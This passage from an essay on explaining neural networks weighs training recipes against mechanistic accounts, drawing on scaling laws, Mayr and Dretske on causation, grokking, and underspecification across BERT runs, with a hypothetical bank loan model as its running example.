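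The weights may also hold much less information than their file size suggests. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random data, which contain no patterns, so a model could do well only by memorising. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) compares this with an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li, whose models, trained on invented biographies, stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times and about 1 bit after 100 times. A model with 70 billion parameters would store 17.5 GB at 2 bits per parameter and 31.5 GB at 3.6 bits. This extrapolation is rough, because the largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion parameters, and because the most that weights can memorise is not the same as the length of their shortest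 description. Even 17.5 GB is more than 40,000 times the size of the training program.

*Requential Coding* (2026) describes a method that compresses networks much further. One network, the teacher, generates training text for another, the student. The sender and the receiver keep identical copies of the student, so at each step the sender sends only the information needed to correct the student's predictions towards the teacher's. When their predictions are nearly the same, this takes very few bits. The total number of bits does not depend on the number of parameters or on how unpredictable the original data were.

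This makes the premise that trained networks are hard to compress look weaker than it did in 2019. But the compressed version, like a zip file, is no easier to understand than the original network. It records a training run that the receiver must replay to recover the student, and the student does not reproduce the teacher exactly.

### Running the recipe and understanding the result

The comparison of tic-tac-toe with Go has a flaw, because Go has a short perfect strategy too. A one-page program could list the rules, search every possible continuation of the game and pick a move that leads to the best guaranteed result. Lillicrap and Kording put the number of possible games above 10 to the power of 10⁴⁸, so the search would never finish in practice. Go therefore lacks a compact description only if the description has to be usable in a reasonable time.

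That requirement is sensible, but the training recipe has to meet it too. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For the model in the table, that is 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3 × 10²⁴. A single chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need about 200 years. Developers finish sooner by using thousands of chips, but nobody can work out what the weights will be by reading the code. The recipe is therefore not a compact description of the trained model in any useful sense unless we ignore computing time, and if we ignore it, we must also count Go as being as compact as tic-tac-toe.

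AlphaZero shows the problem without the complication of a huge dataset. It learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with no human games, so its recipe consists of the rules, a learning algorithm and a seed. The complete recipe is short, so the weights are simple by Kolmogorov's measure. But a short and complete recipe is not an explanation, because a chess player who knows all of it still can't say why AlphaZero gave up a bishop on move twenty. Finzi and colleagues conclude that, for anyone with limited computing power, a description of the algorithm differs from the result of running it for thousands of hours.

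They also tested how much can be learned about a rule's consequences from its length. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off. At every step, a cell's new state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight yes-or-no entries specify any such rule, and all the rules are equally short. Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. The models soon predicted it about as well as possible with rule 15, improved slowly with more computation on rule 54, and made no progress on rule 30.

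A short recipe may thus have consequences that are easy to foresee, practically impossible to foresee, or somewhere in between. A single trained network may have properties of each kind. Researchers may be able to predict some of them from the recipe without training the network, but may discover others only by training it and examining the result.

People can make things well without knowing how they work. Bakers made bread for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast is alive. They knew that dough rises faster in a warm room and that too much salt stops it. This is causal knowledge, and on Woodward's account it explains some differences between loaves, but the bakers still didn't know what was happening inside the dough. Engineers who train networks have an advantage over the bakers because they can record every weight at every step. But that record doesn't by itself explain what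 the finished network does with its weights.

In *What Does It Mean to Understand?*, Ierusalem and Senin (2019) reply to Lillicrap and Kording. They imagine a model with 1,000 weights and a training program of 10,000 lines. We would still understand the program better, even though it is longer, so compactness can't be what makes code understandable. They think we understand code because programmers know how it works at every level and can trace a mistake to its effects. When someone makes a mistake in a network's architecture, there is often no way to say what the mistake will do, or even why it is a mistake.

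Lillicrap and Kording could answer that a well-written program of 10,000 lines has a compact outline. That seems right, but then understanding a program depends more on its organisation than on its length, and a better-organised network might be understandable too.

Ierusalem and Senin propose a very strict standard in place of compactness. A description must cover a system at every level, leave nothing surprising in the step from one level to the next, and hold up against new facts. They say we will understand neural networks when somebody claims that the best model for a task has 100 layers and we can reply that 101 would be better. Few descriptions in any science would meet this standard. They rate the statistical physics of gases poorly, and ordinary software surprises its programmers all the time. But they treat understanding as a matter of degree, and a milder version of their test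 is reasonable. An account that explains a model should let us predict at least some of its behaviour before we observe it, and the training code alone does this poorly.

Lillicrap and Kording also prefer the recipe because it allows useful interventions. They ask us to imagine giving a trained image classifier to someone with no idea how it learned. That person could use it for the task it already performs and little else, while someone with the learning rule, architecture and loss function could build a classifier for something new. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) makes the related point that researchers can fairly easily retrain a network with a different objective or architecture and compare the results, whereas biologists can hardly rerun evolution with one ingredient changed.

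This is a strength of the recipe, and for small networks retraining is a good way to find out which ingredients matter. But few people can afford the experiment for a model that takes 200 chip-years to train. Retraining also usually shows that an ingredient makes a difference without showing how. And the weights have turned out to be more useful than Lillicrap and Kording expected. Developers now routinely adapt another company's released language model to a new task without seeing the original training data. They need a learning rule for this, but most of the benefit comes from the weights they start with. Circuit tracing has also let researchers change a model's answer by editing its internal activity, with no retraining.

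### From a recipe to a theory

The one-parameter network from the first section shows what a theory adds. Its correct parameter value is 3, it starts at θ = 1, and its gradient works out to 8(θ − 3). Substituting this into the update rule gives:

θₜ₊₁ − 3 = (1 − 8η)(θₜ − 3)

Each step multiplies θ's distance from 3 by 1 − 8η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the distance falls to a fifth each time, from 2 to 0.4 to 0.08. With a learning rate of 0.25, θ keeps jumping between 1 and 5, and with anything larger it moves further from 3 at every step. The update rule implies all of this, but someone who has done the algebra can predict the effect of any learning rate without running the training.

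Simon and colleagues want to do something similar for large networks. They call the programme learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that describe how things move under forces. It should start from the basic equations of training, make quantitative predictions that experiments can check, and state where it stops working. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a sympathetic commentary, points out that in deep learning we already know the lowest-level laws, whereas physicists usually found special cases first and the general laws later. Even so, no general theory exists, so anyone who thinks the recipe is the explanation has to say what these researchers are still looking for.

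Some results from toy cases also hold for realistic networks. The 8 in the example above is the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly its slope changes, and training becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η. When researchers train a realistic network on its whole dataset at every step, the curvature typically climbs to about 2/η and then stays near that value. Theorists can explain fairly well why it stops there, but not why it climbs in realistic networks. Simon and colleagues also point to simplified networks whose training can be solved exactly, and which learn the strongest patterns in their data first. They also cite signs that models trained in different ways develop similar internal representations.

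Scaling laws are the best-known regularity. In the simplest form, with enough data and computation, the loss L depends on the number of parameters N like this:

L = a × N^(−α)

Here a and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Taking logarithms gives log L = log a − α log N, so plotting log L against log N gives a straight line. In an invented example, a model with 100 million parameters reaches a loss of 4.0 and one with a billion reaches 3.18. Ten times as many parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.79, so α is about 0.1. Extending the line gives predicted losses of about 2.5 for ten billion parameters and 2.0 for a hundred billion, before anyone has trained either model.

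This answers a what-if question about the recipe without running it at full size. But researchers get the exponent α by training small models and measuring them, not by deriving it from the architecture and the data. Simon and colleagues say that no existing framework can reliably predict the exponent in advance for realistic cases. Many researchers think it mostly reflects structure in the data, though the architecture and the learning rule may matter too. Scaling laws are therefore like Kepler's laws, which described the planets' orbits accurately before Newton explained them. *Thoughts on learning mechanics* argues that predicting an exponent would be a serious test, because it depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm together.

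The transfer of learning rates across widths goes further, because theorists derived it from the recipe. A network's width is the number of neurons in each layer. With the usual settings, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so a developer can't simply reuse a good value from a small model on a large one, and searching for a new value at full size is very expensive.

A simplified case shows why width matters. A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If it has 100 inputs, all equal to 1, and an update raises every weight by 0.01, the sum rises by 1. With 10,000 inputs, the same update raises the sum by 100, which is likely to wreck the training. To keep the change at 1, each weight should move only a hundredth as far. The learning rate should then follow a rule of the form:

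η = η₀ × width^c

In this case c is −1, and η₀ is the same for every width. Real networks need different exponents for different kinds of layer, which theorists found by studying the limit of infinite width. Under any choice of exponents for which training neither diverges nor stalls, the network's internal features either stay almost fixed or develop during training. Since most tasks require features to develop, theorists recommend the second kind of scaling, called the Maximal Update Parameterization. Yang and colleagues tested it on language models of several widths and found that the best learning rate stayed nearly constant.

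A developer can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings on a large one. The theory also explains why the usual settings fail to transfer. The theory is incomplete, because the proof concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the method works as well as it does at practical widths. *Quick paper review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, accepts this method as the notable exception in a field that has otherwise produced little of practical use. The reviewer adds that people can also find the method through experiments or toy models, and reports hearing from engineers that such academic theories have not helped them with large language models.

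All these results concern aggregates: the average loss over many examples, the curvature of the loss, the best learning rate for a given width. Simon and colleagues think it all but hopeless to build theories that follow individual parameters in practical systems. They also write that learning mechanics will be too low-level to settle by itself questions of meaning, such as what a particular feature represents, and they leave those to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for mechanisms inside trained networks. *Quick paper review* says more bluntly that the programme offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned. So even if the programme succeeded completely, the developer might be able to use it to predict what loss the bank's model would reach, but not that the model would mark down gaps in employment.

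Simon and colleagues argue that the lack of a theory after decades of work doesn't show that one is impossible, because the successes of deep learning are recent, there is now far more to measure, and other sciences also took decades. Some people doubt that a theory of simple networks can ever extend to language models. Simon and colleagues agree that this will take a long time, and meanwhile hope for "local theories" of single parts of the system, like the one for learning rates. Others expect AI to understand itself before we do. Simon and colleagues reply that human experts will probably stay involved for some time, and that human oversight needs a theory humans can follow.

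They also respond to the complaint that low-level theories leave out what matters, which is how models behave. They argue that people need to study deep learning at several levels, as they study living things through physics, biology and psychology. They put learning mechanics at the level of physics, the furthest from behaviour. This is a fair defence of the research, but in making it they concede that the theory closest to the recipe is also the furthest from most of what users want explained.

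The last objection is that we need a theory of data instead of a theory of learning. Simon and colleagues say that we need both. In the discussion below *Quick paper review*, a commenter argued that the relevant complexity is probably in the data, because sophisticated theories of learning have had so little success with leading models. The reviewer replied that the learning process must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. That is true, but a theory that covers only the architecture, objective and learning rule would leave out most of what distinguishes language models that share the same training code. There is no satisfactory theory of natural data yet, so theorists know least about the data, which is also the part of the recipe that Lillicrap and Kording could only point to.

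## How a model came to be and how it works now

Suppose theorists could derive from the training recipe that the bank's model would mark applicants down for gaps in employment. A sceptic could still object that this explains how the model got its weights, but not why it refused Ms A. The sceptic would say that the model consists of its weights, and that their origin no longer matters to explaining the refusal. Biologists and philosophers have argued about much the same objection for decades, because an animal also has both a history and a present way of working.

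### Proximate and ultimate causes

In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started flying south on the night of 25 August. He gave four causes. The warbler eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species had evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right signals. The screech owl nesting next to it lacked this constitution. The days had become short enough to make the warbler ready to leave, and a cold air mass with northerly winds passed over that day. Mayr called the short days and the cold air proximate causes, because they act on the individual bird. He called the lack of winter food and the genetic constitution ultimate causes, because they have a history of natural selection over many thousands of generations.

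Mayr held that a complete understanding requires both proximate and ultimate causes. He thought biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that the two sides were asking about different kinds of cause. For example, earlier writers had explained a tadpole's growing legs as an adaptation to life on land. Then an experimenter fed thyroid gland to tadpoles too young to live on land, and they grew legs anyway. The experiment showed what triggers the growth, but the legs may still be an adaptation to life on land.

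An origin explanation of a neural network resembles an account of ultimate causes, and a mechanistic explanation resembles an account of proximate ones. Mayr's article also weakens the complaint that nobody can use the recipe to predict much of a model's behaviour. He pointed out that natural selection explains a great deal and predicts very little. Nobody looking at the reptiles of the Permian period would have guessed which undistinguished branch would give rise to the mammals. So an origin explanation can be correct even if nobody could have made the prediction beforehand, but it then needs other support. Biologists have evidence such as fossils, and the equivalents in machine learning are saved copies of the weights and retraining experiments, which a developer who has only the recipe lacks.

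*Cause and effect in biology revisited* reports that most biologists still accept Mayr's distinction, and that this has had both good and bad effects. One difficulty is that animals can change the conditions under which their descendants evolve, as beavers do when they build dams. The effect is stronger in language models trained with reinforcement learning, because the model writes the answers whose grades determine the next update. How it works at one step is therefore part of its history at the next. The distinction between origin and mechanism is clear only once we pick a moment, such as the day the bank put the model into use.

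Nikolaas Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided the subject into four questions. They carry over to a language model fairly well:

| Question | About the warbler | About the bank's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mechanism | How do short days make the bird ready to fly? | How do the layers turn Ms A's file into a probability of refusal? |
| Development | How did this bird grow up to respond to short days? | How did the weights change during training? |
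| Function | How does migrating help the bird survive? | Did marking down gaps help to lower the loss? |
| Evolution | How did its ancestors come to migrate? | Which earlier models, data and methods did the developer build on? |

The recipe alone answers only part of the evolution question, and it sets the conditions for development but doesn't describe how the development went. It is easy to answer the function question too quickly, because a tendency can be a by-product of something else that lowered the loss.

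### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes fits machines more closely. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates it with the thermostat in his house, which turns on the heater when the temperature drops below 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The drop is the triggering cause, but it doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. For that we need the structuring cause, which is whatever the person who wired the thermostat did years ago. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

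On this scheme, Ms A's file triggered the refusal, and training structured the model so that a file like hers would trigger one. Ludwig adds that something is a structuring cause only relative to a kind of effect and a background condition. For example, if we treat the weights as the background, the bank's system prompt is part of the trigger, since it enters the model together with the file. But if the background is the bank's whole installation, writing the system prompt was a structuring cause, along with training.

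The distinction gives the developer a reasonable answer to the sceptic, but only for one of Ms A's questions. *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) reports that many philosophers thought Dretske had explained the wrong thing: he explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but they wanted to know the state's role in each single case. Similarly, training may explain why the model tends to refuse files with gaps, but not whether the gap or the size of the loan decided Ms A's case.

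Ludwig raises another problem, which he calls the plasticity of behaviour. If you believe that somebody has insulted you, you may do nothing, return the insult or plot revenge, depending on what else you believe and want. An account of how the belief came to cause one of these reactions will not explain the others. Similarly, training may have built a network component that tracks dates because tracking them helped predict the next word in biographies. If that component now affects loan decisions, its history explains why it exists, but not why it makes "refuse" more likely when combined with a lending policy that did not appear in training.

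### Whether the weights make the history irrelevant

The sceptic's objection has an exact version. Let x be the input, including the system prompt, y an output, w the weights and h the whole training history. The model computes its probabilities from x and w, so:

P(y | x, w, h) = P(y | x, w)

Philosophers say in such a case that the weights screen off the history. Once we know the weights and the input, learning the history doesn't change the probability of the output. If these weights give "refuse" a probability of 0.7 for Ms A's file, the probability is 0.7 whether the developer trained the model on web pages or on Victorian novels. The sceptic adds the premise that a factor explains an event only if it changes the event's probability when we hold the other facts fixed, and concludes that the training history doesn't explain any output.

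In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stands nearby. His body disintegrates, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him, Swampman, who walks off and behaves just as Davidson would have. A faulty disk could similarly fill a file with random bits that happen to match the weights of the bank's model. With a hundred billion weights of 16 bits each, the chance is about one in 10 to the power of 480 billion, so it won't happen, but it is logically possible. The accidental network would refuse Ms A with the same probability of 0.7, and circuit tracing would produce the same diagrams. Yet it would have no training data or objective, and no designer would have had any reasons for it.

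We could explain the accidental network's refusals mechanistically just as well as the original's, so a mechanistic explanation doesn't depend on how the weights arose. If the training recipe were the *only* explanation of a model's outputs, the accidental network's refusals would have no explanation, which is very hard to believe.

The history can still explain why a network has the mechanism it has. The original model may mark down gaps rather than ignore them because its training text contained a lot of career advice that treats gaps as a bad sign. The accidental network has the same mechanism by coincidence.

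The sceptic's added premise also rules out far too many explanations. The numbers in a network's last layer, together with the weights that read them out, settle the probabilities, so they screen off Ms A's file just as the weights screen off the training data. By the sceptic's standard, neither the gap in her file nor anything else before the final piece of arithmetic could explain the refusal. Woodward's account avoids this result. Changing the file changes the last layer and thereby the verdict, so the file is a cause that works through the last layer. By the same reasoning, the training data are a cause that works through the weights.

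To see what the history contributes, we have to let the weights vary. Suppose the developer trained many models with the career advice and many without it, and that "refuse" got an average probability of 0.7 in the former case and 0.4 in the latter. Then:

P(refuse | x, advice included) = 0.7
P(refuse | x, advice removed) = 0.4

These invented figures are consistent with the screening-off equation, because that equation holds the weights fixed and these do not.

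The equation also assumes that we know the weights and can calculate what follows from them. In practice, a person learns very little by looking at a 200 GB file of weights, and the training history can be informative. If the developer says all the training text dates from before 2025, the person can infer without running the model that it will probably lack information about later events.

Davidson thought that Swampman couldn't mean anything by his words, because he had never learned them. Dretske also held that what an internal state represents depends on its past. On such views, the units that Anthropic's researchers labelled "Texas" would not represent Texas in an accidental copy of their model. Ludwig finds such views implausible about people, arguing that if you became convinced somebody had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what he did by his reasons. The mechanistic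 explanation holds on either view, because the units would have the same effects in the copy as in the original.

### Selecting models and shaping them

The common comparison of training with evolution can mislead. In 1984 Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, described a classroom in which all the children read at the third-grade level because the school admitted only children who did. The admission test explains why the room contains only such readers, but not why Sam, one of the children, reads at that level. He would read just as well if the school had no test, and we would look to his lessons for the explanation. Sober concluded that natural selection explains how common a trait is in a population but not why an individual has it.

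Karen Neander replied that when selection works over many steps, it helps to create a trait as well as making it common afterwards. Suppose an eye needs a long series of mutations, starting with a light-sensitive patch. Selection spreads the patch through the population, so the next useful mutation can occur in many more animals. In 1995 Sober defended his view that selection still doesn't explain the traits of individuals.

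Gradient descent is more like Sam's lessons than the admission test because it repeatedly changes the same network. We can therefore say that training explains some of this particular model's traits without settling the dispute between Sober and Neander. But developers also select. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at various points in a run, and they abandon runs that go badly. Suppose a developer tests twenty checkpoints and releases the seventeenth because it makes the fewest mistakes in arithmetic. This choice explains why customers get a model that is good at arithmetic, but not why that checkpoint is good at it, which depends on the updates that led to it. Neander's point becomes relevant if the developer continues training from that checkpoint, because the choice then affects which weights can arise later.

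This matters when a developer tells the bank that the model is reliable because unreliable versions failed the tests. That may be true and worth knowing, but it explains only why the developer accepted this version. It doesn't explain how the model came to judge loan files as it does.

### Studying models during training

Most researchers who look for mechanisms in a model study it after training is finished. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, argued in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that this practice invites just-so stories. For centuries, she writes, Europeans believed that a nesting bird felt honoured to find a cuckoo's egg among her own and fed the chick out of hospitality. That story fits the bird's behaviour, and only the history of the two species makes it clear that the cuckoo is exploiting her.

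A pattern inside a finished network can be just as misleading. It may be useless now but left over from early in training, like the human tailbone. It may have helped the network develop something else, or it may be a side effect that never did anything. Experiments on the finished model don't always show which. If removing a component makes the model worse, the model may have relied on it. But Saphra explains in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* that other parts of the network may instead have adapted to cancel out the component's noise, so removing it leaves them correcting for noise that is no longer there.

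This has already happened with selective neurons, which respond to one class of output, such as a particular kind of object in a picture. They looked like a promising way to understand a network. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recount that researchers then found these neurons made networks perform worse, and that later work showed they were left over from early training. People had described the neurons' responses correctly but were wrong to suppose that the finished network needed them.

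Saphra has tested her argument on BERT, a small language model from 2018 that learns by filling in missing words. Its attention heads determine how much information to take from each of the other words, and some specialise in grammar, for example by linking a verb to its object. Earlier researchers had found such heads in finished models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. But when Saphra and her co-authors compared 25 finished models that differed only in their seeds, the strength of these grammatical links had no significant correlation with either the loss or scores on a grammar test.

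Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, therefore trained BERT with three seeds and measured each model at many checkpoints throughout training. In every run, the grammatical links appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, while the loss fell steeply. Just afterwards, the models became much better at the grammar test, in which a model must score the acceptable sentence of a pair higher than the unacceptable one.

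One thing following another is not proof of a cause, so they also intervened. They added a term to the loss:

new loss = usual loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

A positive λ penalises these links and so suppresses them, and a negative λ promotes them. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were as follows:

| Grammatical links | Loss (lower is better) | Grammar score (guessing gives 0.5) |
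| --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the links were suppressed throughout training, the sudden improvement in grammar never came. This is good evidence that BERT normally acquires some of its grammar through these links. Nobody could have learned this from the 25 finished models. BERT can also acquire grammar in other ways, since 0.67 is still well above guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty may also cause damage largely unrelated to grammar, because it discourages heads from using some of the most informative words in the sentence for any purpose. The small advantage from brief suppression disappeared in longer runs.

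In *The Gradient*, Saphra accepts that people can establish simple things about a finished model without studying its training, such as which neurons respond to which properties, and that watching a model train can't replace experiments. Researchers sometimes call the study of how models change during training developmental interpretability. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some researchers in this field want to explain how mechanisms form and disappear during training, while others use the changes between checkpoints to find out how the finished model works.

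Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, go further and want researchers to spend less effort on why a model responded as it did to a particular input, and more on why it developed the behaviour. They grant that companies need answers about particular inputs for product quality and compliance, but consider such answers fundamentally limited as science. An account of the training process can apply to every model it produces, while an account of one model's mechanism might not apply to the next.

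They suggest judging progress by whether researchers can forecast a model's properties before training ends, redirect a run that is going wrong, and eventually design a run that produces the properties they want. They add that even doing all three wouldn't amount to an explanation, because someone could find a successful recipe by trying thousands of variants and still not know why it works. This correction to the developer's claim is helpful because it comes from people who think training is the right place to look.

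Their opponents include people in AI safety who think companies can't wait for a theory and should correct harmful behaviour after training. Biderman and colleagues accept that such corrections are often necessary but argue that they can be shallow. When DALL-E 2, an OpenAI image generator, drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. In Dretske's terms, OpenAI changed the trigger but not the structure.

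Some regularities in training hold across many different models. Early on, a language model's predictions mostly follow how common each word is. Later they follow which words tend to appear in pairs, and then in threes. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen compared more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, spanning three architectures and two datasets, and found that the models went through very similar phases.

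But a pattern that nearly all models share can't explain why one model marks down gaps in employment and another doesn't. Origin explanations of such tendencies are still weak. Biderman and colleagues give the example of an image generator that should match the real share of women in each profession. Nobody knows what share of the training pictures should show women to achieve this, and copying the target share doesn't work. Ms A, who is asking about one output, also has little use for a general account of how such models develop.

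### A network with both explanations

Researchers have worked out how one very small network does its task and much of how it came to do it that way. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113). There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30 percent of them.

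The researchers found that the network adds by rotating. It places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs with formulas from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

This gives the network the position of a + b on the circle. It also takes care of starting again after 112, because 150 and 37 lie at exactly the same angle. To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate c roughly by

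cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the correct one. For 100 + 50 and k = 14, the correct answer, 37, scores 1 and 45 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 37 scores 5, while 45 scores about 1.4 and 38 about −2.

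Nanda and colleagues tested this account by editing the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Deleting everything else reduced it by 70 percent, so the rest was mostly noise. Few explanations of a neural network have passed such a strict test. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same method of addition in a network with a quite different architecture.

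The network soon got all its training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it quite suddenly became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen. This delayed success is known as grokking. The network had been learning the method gradually, though. Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies at many points in the run and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, it did no worse, because it was memorising answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the damage from the deletion grew steadily, so the network was relying more and more on rotation even for pairs it had memorised. Its results on unseen pairs hardly changed in that time, then improved between 9,400 and 14,000 as the memorised answers faded out of the weights.

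Weight decay, one part of the training recipe, accounts for much of this. It shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking. Rotation needs smaller weights than a memorised table of answers does, so once the network could do the task by rotation, weight decay gradually removed the table. With less weight decay, the change took much longer. Without weight decay or some similar pressure on the weights, the network never got beyond memorising.

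The mechanism and the history support different predictions. Someone who knows the mechanism can predict that deleting frequency 35 will ruin the network's answers and that deleting frequency 20 will not. Nobody could work that out from the training recipe, which doesn't mention circles or cosines. Someone who knows the history can say what would have happened without weight decay, or if the researchers had stopped after 5,000 passes, which nobody could read off the final weights. If the same weights had arisen by accident, the account of rotation would still be correct, but the account of weight decay would be false.

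*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses this case to show that studying mechanisms can also help explain how networks learn. Nanda and colleagues had the full training recipe from the start, but they could track the five frequencies through the run only because they already knew that the finished network used them. This suggests that having the recipe doesn't make mechanistic research unnecessary.

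However, the network is tiny, its task has exact answers, and the analysis took a lot of manual work. Nanda and colleagues could describe what led up to the sudden improvement but couldn't predict when it would come. Neither explanation shows why this network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 rather than five others. Many others would work, and some networks trained on the same sums have learned a different algorithm.

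## Whether the same recipe gives the same behaviour

The random seed probably determined which five frequencies Nanda and colleagues' network uses, and the bank's model may mark down applicants with gaps in employment for a similarly accidental reason. To find out, the developer would have to train models with the same recipe but different seeds and compare their behaviour.

### Counting runs

A recipe answers the question "why this tendency rather than that one?" only if it makes the one likelier than the other. To test whether a particular ingredient is responsible, the developer can compare

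P(tendency | recipe) with P(tendency | altered recipe)

where each probability is the share of seeds that lead to a model with the tendency. Suppose the developer trains 20 models with career advice in the data and 20 without it, and counts how many mark down gaps. Here are three invented results:

| With the advice | Without it | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 | The advice explains why these models mark down gaps rather than ignore them |
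| 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | The recipe explains neither the presence of the tendency nor its absence |
| 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | The recipe favours the tendency, but the advice isn't the reason |

Results can also fall in between. If 6 of 20 models have the tendency with the advice and none without it, the advice is a cause, much as syphilis is a cause of paresis. But the advice doesn't explain why this model has the tendency when most models from the same recipe don't.

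Twenty runs give only a rough estimate. A result of 18 out of 20 is consistent with a true share from about 70 to 97 percent, and 10 out of 20 with one from about 30 to 70 percent. The difference between 18 and 2 is therefore convincing, but one between 12 and 8 would mean little.

Even if the recipe and the seed together fix the weights, the seed does not complete the explanation, because its link to the behaviour is very fragile. Using seed 7 rather than seed 8 may have made the difference, but if the developer changed the learning rate slightly, seed 7 might well produce the opposite tendency. Nobody could predict what seed 9 will do from what seed 7 did. In Woodward's terms, the generalisation from seed to behaviour has almost no invariance.

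### Why runs can differ

The one-parameter network from the first section had a single solution, θ = 3, but a network with two parameters can have many. Suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by its own parameter and adds the results, and its only training example has both inputs equal to 2 and a correct output of 6. Any two parameters that add up to 3 fit this example perfectly. Because the inputs are equal, the gradients are equal too, so training moves both parameters by the same amount and keeps the difference between them fixed. Parameters that start at 1 and 0 end at 2 and 1, while parameters that start at 0 and 1 end at 1 and 2. Both networks have a loss of zero, but for the inputs 2 and 0 the first returns 4 and the second returns 2.

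Now suppose the inputs represent missed payments and gaps in employment, and everyone in the training data had both or neither. The data then doesn't determine which counts for more. Ms A has a gap but no missed payments, so her assessment would depend on the starting weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new examples of the same kind as the training data. They distinguish this from a more familiar problem, where every good model trained on the same data is likely to have the same fault. For example, doctors often draw on the skin around lesions they think are cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of these lesions can learn to look for the ink. With underspecification, some models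 have a fault and others don't, but they all do equally well on the standard test.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They changed training details such as the random seed, which left the standard scores the same, and then gave the models harder tests on specific points. They found it in all four areas.

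### One hundred copies of BERT

In the best-known experiment on this, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned the same pre-trained copy of BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test, and pairs of models gave the same answer to 93.1 percent of the questions on average.

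The harder test contained sentence pairs that break a crude rule, that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. All the words of "the lawyer visited the doctor" appear in "the doctor visited the lawyer", but it doesn't follow from it. On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, the models scored between 0 and 66.2 percent, with an average of 19 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent.

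By contrast, none of the 100 models got more than 4 percent of the questions on passive sentences right. These questions tested whether a model recognised that, for example, "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply that the senators helped the managers. The recipe made failure on passives practically certain, but performance on the closely related swaps depended largely on the seed. McCoy and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with an altered recipe, so it doesn't show how changing the recipe would affect either result.

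Some of the measured variation between runs comes from luck with a limited number of test questions rather than from real differences between the models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. For the smaller one, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the researchers estimated that this would fall to 0.21 with an unlimited supply of questions. For the larger one, they estimated that it would still be 2.08.

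Luck with the questions can't explain the spread in scores that McCoy and colleagues found. If every model had the same 19 percent chance of getting a swap right, their scores on even 100 separate questions would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, but the actual standard deviation was 17. The models' weights also differ systematically. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the models relying on the crude rule and the models that did better lie in separate regions of low loss.

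### Repeated training of language models

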